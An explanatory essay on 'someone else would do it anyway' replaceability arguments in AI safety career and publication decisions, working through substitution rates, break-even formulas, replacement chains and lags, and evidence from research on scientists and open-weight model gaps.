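# Replaceability arguments in AI safety decisions: when "someone else would do it anyway" is a sound reason and when it is an excuse

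## What a replaceability argument claims, and how it reached AI safety

A replaceability argument is an argument that an act does less harm than it appears to, or even some good, because somebody else would do it if the person deciding didn't. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, the argument often comes up over jobs. For example, a software engineer might be offered a job training larger models at one of the companies that build the most advanced ones, and suspect that this work makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely. But the pay is excellent and many people applied. The argument is that if the engineer turns the offer down, the company will offer the job to the next candidate, the models will come out more or less on schedule, and nobody will be any safer.

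A company like this, which trains the most capable AI models, is called a frontier lab; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The engineer would do capabilities work there, meaning research or engineering that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Some work does both. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many researchers count it as a safety technique, and it has arguably sped up the whole field. Training ever larger models is more clearly capabilities work, and 80,000 Hours thinks it probably does more than any other work to hasten AI that could transform society.

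### Two forms of the argument

The engineer has used the no-difference form of the argument, in which the outcome is the same whoever acts. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn says this is often listed as a core idea of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. He thinks people greatly exaggerate its force.

Another engineer with the same offer might instead argue that somebody is going to do this job, and since most of the people who could do it barely think about catastrophe, it had better go to somebody who does. This is the someone-worse form, in which acting leads to a better outcome because your replacement would do more harm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay whose author always advises against working at a lab, lists this among the common arguments for doing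 so.

The two forms are easy to confuse, but they rest on different premises. The no-difference form works only if the company would soon fill the job with someone who does the work about as well. The engineer's motives are irrelevant to it. Even when it succeeds, it only removes an objection, so the engineer still needs some other reason for wanting the job, such as the salary or the training.

The someone-worse form holds only if the engineer would be better than the replacement and the job leaves room for that difference to affect the work. An engineer who worries about catastrophe but spends the day making training runs faster may well produce the same work as an indifferent one. When the premise does hold, it supports a much stronger conclusion, that the engineer has a reason to take the job even if it pays badly.

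An engineer can't be both interchangeable with the next candidate and better than them at the same task, so a consistent replaceability argument has to treat capabilities work and safety work separately. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* sets out three conditions for such an argument. The engineer must be no better than the alternative hire at capabilities work, must make a real difference to safety, and must have nothing more useful to do outside the lab because policy is hopeless. The piece expresses doubt that labs leave much room for useful safety work and calls the despair about policy an unforced error. It allows that the assumption about capabilities work may well be true, but objects to letting humanity's future depend on someone not being too good at their job.

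That assumption deserves more suspicion because labs hire selectively. As 80,000 Hours points out, an offer is some reason to believe that you would do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better means doing more harm.

Both forms differ from the argument that one person's share is tiny, though people often confuse them with it. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who estimates that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had around 6,000 authors in 2021, so one more researcher adds one part in 6,000. That fraction would be the same even if nobody else would have done the researcher's work. Whether it is negligible depends on how much harm the whole field does.

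### The surgeon

Both forms compare what happens with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the person or company had acted otherwise. The standard example is a surgeon. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* describes a version from the organisation's early days in which you become a surgeon and perform 100 life-saving operations. If you had not taken the post, another surgeon probably would have, and would have saved many of the same patients. Your counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with you in the post and what would have happened without you, which is smaller than the 100 lives a naive count would credit to you.

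Jeff Kaufman worked through a longer version in *Replaceability* (2012). A surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, saves about 4,000 lives. Suppose she tires of the job and retires at 47, before she has performed about 2,000 of those operations. Her colleagues work somewhat more while the hospital looks for a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have saved.

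Using an average can lead to the same mistake. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* estimates that a British doctor saves about 70 lives over a career, by dividing medicine's whole contribution to health and longevity by the number of doctors. This average overstates the loss from having one doctor fewer, because the others would treat at least some of the most urgent patients.

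The surgeon example is persuasive partly because a hospital has a set number of posts and a strong reason to keep its operating theatre staffed. Many employers are different. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires as many qualified people as it can find, so a new recruit takes nobody else's place. An engineer who applies the surgeon example to a frontier lab is assuming that labs hire the way hospitals do.

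### From bankers to AI engineers

Much of the vocabulary came to AI safety from career advice. In its early years, 80,000 Hours made the case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the salary. Many of the best-paid jobs had bad reputations. In *The replaceability effect*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2012, Sebastian Farquhar assumed for the sake of argument that investment banking is pretty bad and asked whether it is therefore bad to become a banker. It may not be if another banker would otherwise take the job.

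William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, defended the idea in an academic paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Without her, the charity would hire somebody slightly less efficient who would save nine, so hiring Sophie saves only one more life a week. If she instead takes a lucrative job and gives the money away, nearly all her donations are additional, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated very little.

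MacAskill concluded that giving from a well-paid and harmless career typically does more good than charity work. Replaceability contributed only modestly to that conclusion. In MacAskill's rough calculation, the philanthropist does 40 times as much good as the charity worker: a factor of two for being able to pay for two charity workers, a factor of ten for choosing a more effective charity, and a factor of two for replaceability, assuming that half the benefit of the charity job would have happened anyway.

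The replaceability argument matters far more to a second, more contentious claim, that it is often better still to take a morally controversial job if it pays more. In this case, Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Somebody else would take the job if she refused it, so MacAskill argues that she makes people worse off only if she causes more carbon dioxide emissions than her replacement would have. MacAskill sees no reason to expect that. She might even cause less, because she cares about the climate and, according to MacAskill, the typical petroleum engineer does not. MacAskill hopes the someone-worse form of the argument applies here, and falls back on the no-difference form if it doesn't. MacAskill also answers objections about harm and integrity, and declines to defend careers such as contract killing.

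The paper's most striking real case is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis to earn money that he used to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. His case is a good example of the someone-worse form of the argument, but it is demanding to follow because part of what he achieved came from doing the job badly on purpose. Most people who accept an offer from a frontier lab presumably don't intend to do that.

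Two years later, in a July 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd, another co-founder, partly retreated from the argument. He still thought the surgeon argument was a good one but complained that people misused it in two ways. Some people considering a harmful job, such as certain jobs in finance, reasoned that the harm did not matter because someone else would do it. Others considering a job at a valuable nonprofit reasoned that they would achieve little there because someone else would do that too. Both groups assumed that being replaceable left them with little or no impact, but the surgeon example shows only that your true impact is less than it looks, not how much less. Even if it is half, a job that appears to do a lot of harm still does a lot.

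Todd also doubted that people could usually find out how much less. The employer might be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. The person with the offer is the top candidate, and often clearly better than the runner-up. The runner-up is now free to work elsewhere, with further effects that are hard to trace. In the engineer's case, the runner-up may join a rival lab, and the industry would then still gain a capabilities worker.

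Todd ended by apologising that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, suggesting that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used it as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It had also been slow to correct people who made too much of the idea. Todd feared that some of them had avoided good jobs as a result, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself. Todd still considered replaceability a reason for earning to give, though a relatively weak one. Anyone who wanted to rely on it elsewhere would have to research the particular case, for example by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

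People still made the argument after the apology. When 80,000 Hours came to advise on jobs at AI companies, it heard that so many people apply to them that even somewhat harmful work makes no real difference. 80,000 Hours did not find this very strong, partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case hiring one more engineer means that more work gets done. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page for OpenAI's staff, describes people at frontier companies as having rare expertise and influence. But this is mostly about what they could do with their position, and an engineer might have rare influence while being easy to replace in their technical work.

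Safety researchers inside the labs are also drawn to the argument. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that if these researchers stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic soon afterwards, gave the journalist Harry Booth a bleaker account in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Coxon said colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to put their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Their reasoning is closer to the no-difference form, since they see the whole race as something no individual can change.

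The decision closest to the old career advice is whether to join or stay at a lab. Similarly, a researcher who has found a way to make models more powerful may decide whether to publish it by reasoning that another group will publish the same thing within months. Someone who knows of a lab's failings may not criticise it publicly for fear that its customers and staff will move to a more reckless rival. A company may race to build a dangerous system because it expects someone worse to build it otherwise, reasoning that goes back to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

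The dispute over racing is now public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN in 2026 that the wrong people would end up in control of AI if the company developed it too slowly, according to *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. Bengio rejects this claim, which could be true of at most one company.

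According to 凤凰网科技, Coxon objects that the inevitability of a race is no reason to join it. Coxon also argues that Anthropic did much to start the latest race, over AI systems that build their own successors, because its leaders believed that race was inevitable. If Coxon is right, the company helped create the counterfactual it used to justify taking part. The surgeon's case is different because her decision to keep operating does not increase the number of people who need an operation.

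## Writing the argument out and finding its break-even point

"Someone else would do it anyway" is a comparison between the harm you would do, Hm, and the harm your replacement would do, Hr, measured in the same units. Let s be the substitution rate, the share of the work that would still happen if you withdrew. It runs from 0, when nobody would step in, to 1, when all of the work would go ahead without you. Since nobody knows s in advance, it is usually an expected value. A 60% chance that somebody takes over all of the work and a certainty that somebody takes over 60% of it both give s = 0.6.

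If you act, the harm is Hm. If you refrain, it is s × Hr. Acting therefore adds

Hm − s × Hr

to the total, and it reduces harm only if s is greater than Hm/Hr. That ratio is the break-even point.

Suppose an engineer who worries about catastrophe would do 8 units of harm in a job at a frontier lab, and the next candidate, who doesn't worry, would do 10. The break-even value of s is 0.8. If s is only 0.6, accepting the job leads to 8 units of harm and refusing it leads to 6, so accepting does more harm even though the next candidate would be worse.

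The quality gap, or how much less harmful you are than your replacement, determines how far s can fall below 1 before the argument fails. An engineer who is 20% less harmful needs s to be above 0.8, and one who is 5% less harmful needs it to be above 0.95. Oskar Schindler ran his factories badly on purpose, so the argument could have held for him at a much lower s. If he did 2 units of harm where another manager would have done 10, he needed s to be above only 0.2.

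In the no-difference form of the argument, Hm and Hr are equal, so the break-even point is 1 and acting can never reduce harm. Acting adds (1 − s) × Hm of harm, which is zero only if the replacement is certain and complete. The petrochemical example in MacAskill's paper in effect sets s at 1. If s were 0.9, and Sophie and her replacement polluted equally, her taking the job would add a tenth of its emissions.

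If you are better at harmful work than the next candidate, the break-even point rises above 1. In a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd says it would not be crazy to think that the top candidate for a job could have twice the impact of the marginal one. He adds that a large number of applicants doesn't mean the best two are close. Todd is talking about jobs that do good, but if the top candidate for capabilities work also has twice the impact, the break-even point for that candidate is 2, which s can't reach because it can't be higher than 1.

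The formula also needs a term for any harm other people do because you acted, such as by speeding up when you enter a race. If this response adds 1 unit of harm in the engineer's case, acting leads to 9 units and the break-even point rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The term is probably small for a single hire, but for a company that enters a race it could be larger than everything else in the calculation. Coxon, who complains that Anthropic helped to start the race it cites, is in effect claiming that this term was large.

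### Estimating s from supply and demand

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) tries to work out from textbook economics how many more jobs of a given type come into being when one more person becomes willing to do that type of job. The answer is zero if everyone is fully replaceable and one if nobody is. In a competitive market with many employers and many similar workers, it lies somewhere in between.

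When you enter the market, labour becomes slightly more plentiful and pay falls slightly. Employers respond by creating some extra jobs, while some of the people who would have done this work go and do something else. How much of each happens depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage of workers who leave when pay falls by 1%. Pay stops falling once the new jobs and the departures together have made room for one person, namely you. The departures' share of that room is the share of your work that would have happened without you:

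s = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The remaining 1 − s is the number of jobs your entry creates. Kuhn uses the same fractions in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, but to describe how applicants and firms divide the gains from an extra applicant.

With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, s is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and the engineer who does 8 units of harm instead of 10 would break even. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, s is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and the same engineer would do substantial net harm by taking the job. If the two elasticities are equal, s is 0.5.

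This applies even to one person. 80,000 Hours accepts that most employers ignore a change as small as one more engineer looking for work. But if a thousand extra workers would affect pay, each of them has a thousandth of that effect on average. An employer that ignored the earlier arrivals may reconsider what it pays when one more appears.

The article's tentative estimates for different kinds of work, converted into substitution rates, are as follows.

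| Hiring situation | Example | Extra jobs per entrant | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of places is fixed | Training places for British barristers and doctors | About 0 | About 1 |
| Workers can easily move to other industries | Banking, consultancy | Less than 0.5 | More than 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Perhaps 0 to 0.5 |
| Employers can't find enough suitable people | GiveWell, which evaluates charities | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

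AI engineers don't fit neatly into any row because they could easily take other software jobs, which raises s, but many of them particularly want to work on AI, which lowers it. Scarce skills don't determine s either. 80,000 Hours gives programming as an example of work that employers cannot easily replace with anything else, so they want roughly the same number of programmers even if pay changes. This inelastic demand raises s.

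The value of s also depends on whether you measure it for one employer or for the whole field. In a competitive market, a single employer can fill a post at the going rate, so its s is close to 1. But the person it hires instead of you might otherwise have done similar work for another employer. If the harm comes from the whole field's progress, the relevant s is the one for the whole field, which will usually be lower. A large number of applicants to one lab is therefore weak evidence that capabilities work across the field would go on unchanged without you.

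The model's answers are also imprecise. It counts jobs, not the amount of work people do, which matters more because employers may respond to lower pay by giving existing staff longer hours. It also treats all workers as equally skilled. Economists rarely know the elasticities for a particular industry. 80,000 Hours cites one study that estimated the supply elasticity of nurses to an individual hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that estimated it at 0.1. If the demand elasticity were 1, those estimates would imply values of s from about 0.09 to 0.79.

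Todd's estimates reflect this uncertainty. In a comment on *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, he wrote that one more person entering a standard job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, so s is also between 0.2 and 0.8. In the 80,000 Hours interview he guessed that the average correction was 0.5, which the interviewer, Arden Koehler, called suspiciously convenient.

Todd also argued that a correction of about half is rarely worth dwelling on, because other uncertainties in choosing a career are much larger. That seems right for someone comparing two useful jobs, one of which might do ten times as much good as the other. It doesn't apply to the someone-worse form of the argument, where the size of the correction decides whether taking the job is good or bad. If s is 0.5, the argument works only if the engineer would do less than half as much harm as the next candidate.

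### Threshold hiring

Kuhn calls Jane Street's practice of hiring everyone who clears a certain standard "threshold hiring". In the elasticity formula, it corresponds to infinite demand elasticity, which makes s zero.

An economist might object that a firm short of good people ought to pay more or spend more on recruitment until it has enough. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* answers that technical talent may be so scarce that much higher pay would not attract more of it, and that firms with high profit margins can keep allocating their resources badly for a long time. Kuhn adds that even if threshold hiring is irrational, an applicant should go by what the firm does.

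Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He asked how the firm had set its threshold. A firm wants to hire anyone who will make it money, and how good that person has to be depends on how crowded the sector is. The threshold slowly rises as people enter finance and falls as they leave, which offsets part of what any one person adds. So a firm may sincerely report that it hires everyone good enough, while the sector behaves much as the supply-and-demand model predicts. Christiano would therefore be reluctant to treat the elasticity as infinite.

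How much this matters depends on how long the adjustment takes. Todd points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a fast-growing organisation may be far from the size at which it would stop growing. A startup with 50 employees that could eventually use 1,000 might hire everyone above its standard for years. Many people stay in a job for only a few years, and during that time s would be close to zero, even if Christiano is right about the longer run.

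The value of s also depends on the reason for the shortage. Todd describes companies that are hiring rapidly but have too few managers to hire any faster. If managers' time is the limit, a new recruit uses some of the time that would have gone to recruiting and training someone else, so s is higher than the rapid hiring suggests. It is near zero only if the company is short of people who meet its standard. In its economics article, 80,000 Hours expects this to be common only in highly specialised work and rare at entry level.

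### The chain of replacements

So far the calculation has compared you only with the person who would have had your job. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the Simple Analysis. MacAskill's comparison of Sophie with the charity's next choice is an example. Todd objects that this leaves out the Iteration Effect, in which the person you displace takes another job, whoever would have had that job goes elsewhere, and so on down a chain. The Sophisticated Analysis adds up the difference made at every step.

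In charity work, the chain tends to make you more valuable than the Simple Analysis implies. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a software developer who takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up, who is nearly as good, goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have had a weaker developer. That weaker developer goes to Charity C and replaces someone who was not really qualified. All three charities are better off, even though the difference between the first two candidates may be tiny.

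The same reasoning can make things worse when the work is harmful. The engineer might do 8 units of harm at a lab where the runner-up would have done 10, but the runner-up might then look for work elsewhere.

If the runner-up leaves AI to write accounting software, the Simple Analysis is correct and the engineer has reduced harm by 2 units. If the runner-up instead joins a rival lab that had been unable to fill a similar post, and does 10 units of harm there, the total is 18 units, compared with 10 if the engineer had refused. The engineer has then added 8 units, the same figure a naive count would give, even though the first lab would certainly have filled the job.

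In an intermediate case, the rival lab had another candidate, who would have done 9 units of harm and who now leaves the field. Total harm with the engineer is still 18 units, but without the engineer it would have been 19, so harm falls by 1 unit.

How the chain ends matters most. You have added a worker if the last person fills a post that would have stayed empty, but if the last person leaves the field, you have mostly changed who does the work. Hardly anyone can follow a real chain that far, which is a good reason to use an estimate of s for the whole field. The elasticity formula already includes the people who leave, so anyone using it with a field-wide s should not count the chain again.

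The alternative job has its own chain of replacements. Farquhar pointed out in the banking article for 80,000 Hours that if you turn down one job and take another, you deny that second job to someone else. He thought these effects were small in banking because competition for the jobs was so strong. They may be larger in fields with few qualified people, where each person's absence leaves a noticeable gap.

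### When refusing only causes a delay

Even if someone else is certain to do what you declined to do, it will take time before they do it. During this replacement lag, your refusal prevents all of the harm you would have done. The post on coworkers who share your values makes the same point about good work, where your impact counts in full until the employer could have recruited somebody else.

For a job that lasts several years, the lag can be included in s. Suppose the engineer would stay for four years and do 8 units of harm a year, or 32 in total. A replacement doing 10 units a year would do 40 over the same period if they started at once. If they started six months late, they would do 35, so the engineer would still reduce harm by taking the job. If they started a year late, they would do 30, so the engineer would increase harm by taking it. The break-even lag is a fifth of the four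 years, or a little under ten months. If the engineer would stay for less time, a shorter lag is enough to defeat the argument.

A one-off act, such as publishing a discovery, is different. If another group will certainly find the same thing in six months, keeping it secret only delays its publication. The long-run substitution rate is 1, so all the value of secrecy comes from the six-month delay.

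Such a delay helps if the harm builds up over time, because there will be less of it by any given date. It also helps if people use the time to prepare, for example by finding a defence or agreeing on rules, so that the discovery does less damage. If neither is true, the delay achieves nothing, and it could even be harmful if it lets a more reckless group make the discovery first.

People disagree about how much extra time would be useful. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Dario Amodei's argument that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably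 require an international agreement. Lifland still wants to gain time, partly to negotiate one. On that view, a delay of a few months is much more useful if somebody uses it to get an agreement than if the race resumes afterward.

The length of a delay can also be surprising. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock put this into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by 126 days. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, which postponed it by 37 days. Researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, and this keeps the delays from being longer. The replacement here is an older model rather than a person, and it is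 available immediately.

One person's absence delays progress in AI by much less time than the post stays empty. If 6,000 people contributed equally to that progress, leaving one post empty for three months would set the field back by about 22 minutes. That might still matter if enough is at stake, but an engineer who turns down a job shouldn't claim to have delayed dangerous AI by three months.

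### Discounting the good as well as the harm

People who use replaceability to excuse the harm in a job often still count the good in full. A researcher might say that a lab would train its models anyway, so their contribution to the models hardly matters, and that the safety work they do there is valuable. But the lab might have found somebody else to do the safety work too. The symmetry rule is that anyone who discounts the harm they do by s has to discount the good they do in the same way.

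Suppose the job does 6 units of good and 8 units of harm, your replacement would do the same, and s is 0.75. If you discount only the harm, you get 6 units of good against 2 of harm, and the job looks clearly good. If you discount both, you get 1.5 units of good against 2 of harm, so taking the job is slightly bad. More generally, if you and your replacement would do the same things, the effect of your taking the job is (1 − s) times the job's net effect. Replaceability can shrink that effect to almost nothing, but it can't turn a harmful job into a beneficial one. Taking a harmful job can do net good only if you do the work differently from your replacement or do some good outside it.

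In its 2015 article, 80,000 Hours applied the same discount to good and harm, but MacAskill's earlier paper is not quite even-handed. MacAskill assumes that only half of the benefit of a charity job would happen anyway, but that all of the harm of a petrochemical job would, although many people compete for both. He chose one half to be conservative, since a higher figure would have made charity work look even less valuable. But a conservative figure for the petrochemical job would also have been below 1, and at one half Sophie would be responsible for half of the job's emissions. Her donations might well do enough good to outweigh that, but she could no longer say that nobody was worse off.

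The symmetry rule allows different replacement rates for harms and benefits if there is evidence for each. Sophie's donations are harder to replace than her engineering, and a lab might have many applicants for capabilities work but few who could do a particular kind of safety research. Someone who uses different rates should be suspicious if the harm is always the replaceable part. The rule also applies to chains of replacement. If you take credit when the runner-up goes on to do safety work elsewhere, you have to accept the blame when the runner-up joins a rival lab's capabilities team.

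### What an argument has to state

Anyone who makes a replaceability argument should be able to give at least a rough figure or a range for each of the following:

- the harm you would do, and what you would do instead if you refused
- the harm your replacement would do, with some reason to think that it would be greater or smaller than yours
- the substitution rate, and whether it applies to one employer or to the whole field
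- the replacement lag, and what anybody would do with the time
- the induced response, if your acting would lead others to do more or less
- the good you would do, with its own substitution rate
- the break-even point, and whether your whole range for s lies above it

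## What evidence there is about substitution

Nobody has measured the substitution rate for capabilities work at frontier labs. Doing so would require observing the field both with and without a particular engineer or company. Researchers have instead studied cases in which a scientist died or lost a race to publish, and analysts have tracked how closely AI companies follow one another. On a few occasions, a company has turned down work that another then took on. Much of this evidence comes from other fields or concerns unusual people, so it is more useful for checking a guess about s than for producing one.

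### People

Unexpected deaths are useful to economists because the people who die don't choose the timing. A researcher who resigns, by contrast, may be leaving a field that is already running out of ideas and would have declined anyway.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the coauthors of 112 leading academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. According to MIT News, which reported on an early draft, the decline began only several years after the death, and collaborations already under way did not suffer. A university could therefore have hired a successor promptly and seen no change in its current projects, while its staff still missed ideas the dead scientist would have given them. A lab that fills a senior post within weeks may be in the same position.

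Collaborators are only a small part of a field, and other people may move in. To test whether they do, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. An algorithm compared titles, abstracts and keywords to find other papers on the same topics as those these stars had led in their last five years. This produced 3,076 subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive. When counting the papers in each subfield, they excluded the star's own, since the death would automatically reduce those.

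Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total activity rose by about 5%, although this estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero. The outsiders' contribution grew gradually and took about five years to make up fully for the collaborators' decline.

Most of the newcomers came from other fields and had not been competing with the star. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different and more recent research. Much of their work was important, and the number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. The stars had rarely been in a position to keep these people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels awarding US government grants for medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay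 and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge such an eminent figure.

These results partly support the no-difference form of the argument. Other people filled the gap but did different work, so a particular line of research may depend on one person even if the amount of research in the field doesn't. The results also give a leading capabilities researcher reason to doubt that resigning would slow the field, because newcomers might produce more important work than the people who left.

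The study does not give a value for s because it leaves out the star's own papers, but a rough calculation is possible. A rise of 5% is one extra paper for every 20 that other people would have written anyway. If the star had also been writing one paper for every 20 by others, the newcomers replaced all of the star's output and s is about 1. If the star had been writing two for every 20, they replaced half of it and s is about 0.5.

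Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields that organise research differently, such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few very large teams do the work. Frontier AI is more like particle physics. An outsider with a good idea can enter a subfield of biology with an ordinary grant, but can't train a frontier model with one. But a lab can recruit a successor immediately, while a subfield gets one only when another researcher takes an interest. The stars in the study were also drawn from roughly the top 5% of their profession, and the typical engineer with an offer from a lab is probably easier to replace.

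The pay AI companies offer suggests that they consider a few people very hard to replace. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The *New York Times* reported that summer that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

A company with an enormous computing budget can sensibly pay a great deal for a slightly better researcher, so such offers don't prove that s is low. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on computing, and one candidate would get 0.5% more out of it than the next. That difference is worth $250 million to the company, even though the next candidate would do almost all of the same work.

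Poaching is also better evidence about individual employers than about the whole field. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, lost its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and another co-founder, Luke Metz, to OpenAI. It named Soumith Chintala as its new chief technology officer the same day, but the quick appointment doesn't show how well the start-up's research went afterwards. Zoph and Metz also kept working in AI, so their move can't show what the field would have lost if they had left it.

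### Discoveries

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 such cases. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton reported that 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and the rest more.

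A list of duplicated discoveries can't show how common duplication is, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a model that can be used to estimate how many discoveries are left out. He imagined blindfolded people reaching into a tree for apples. Some apples are grabbed by several people, some by one and some by none. If each discovery has m independent finders on average, and chance alone determines who finds what, the number of finders per discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events.

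In a Poisson distribution, the number of cases with exactly three finders, divided by the number with exactly two, is m/3. Merton's figures give 51/179, or 0.285, so m is about 0.85. If you have made a discovery, the chance that at least one other person would have made it too is then

1 − e^(−0.85) ≈ 0.57

This figure is close to Todd's guess of 0.5 for jobs, but the two are unrelated. The estimate is also very rough, because Merton could only include duplications that historians had noticed, and Price's model treats every discovery as equally easy to find. It could be too low, since people often abandon a project when somebody else publishes the answer, and many who would have succeeded are never counted.

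The replacement lag in these cases was often long. The discoveries fell within a single year in only about a fifth of Merton's cases, and were at least ten years apart in about a third. This list therefore gives little support to an AI researcher who expects a rival to publish the same method within months, even if someone is bound to find it eventually. But lags in AI are probably shorter, because far more people now do research and they learn of each other's results much sooner.

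Economists have observed close races more directly. Biologists who work out a protein's structure deposit it in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish. In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to find pairs of teams that had worked on the same structure without seeing each other's answer. The losing team was only 2.5% less likely to publish, but it was 18% less likely to publish in a leading journal, and its papers received about 20% fewer citations.

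In these races s was close to 1 and the lag was short, since the second team had usually finished or nearly finished. But Hill and Stein chose cases in which two teams had got that far, so their results can't show how often a project has a rival at all, which a researcher deciding whether to publish would need to know.

*Race to the Bottom*, another paper by Hill and Stein, helps a little with that. It found that structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and less carefully. So s is probably highest for work that everybody in a field can see is worth doing. Training a larger AI model by a familiar method is work of this kind, but developing a method that surprises other experts is not. A researcher who thinks an idea is brilliant and original therefore has less reason to assume that somebody else is about to publish it.

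### Models

AI offers a more direct measure of replacement lag, the time followers take to match the leaders. Most comparisons involve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's own service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days at its release on 4 November, then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier models, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and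 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train a model for public tests deliberately, or the questions may leak into its training data, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

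The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a slightly longer gap than AISI's latest figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

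These lags give values of s for a limited period. Suppose a model would do harm at a steady rate for a year after its release. If someone else would release an equivalent four months later, s for that year is 8/12, or about 0.67. A lag of seven months gives about 0.42, and ten months about 0.17. So even if China will have an equivalent within the year, a refusal can still prevent most of that year's harm.

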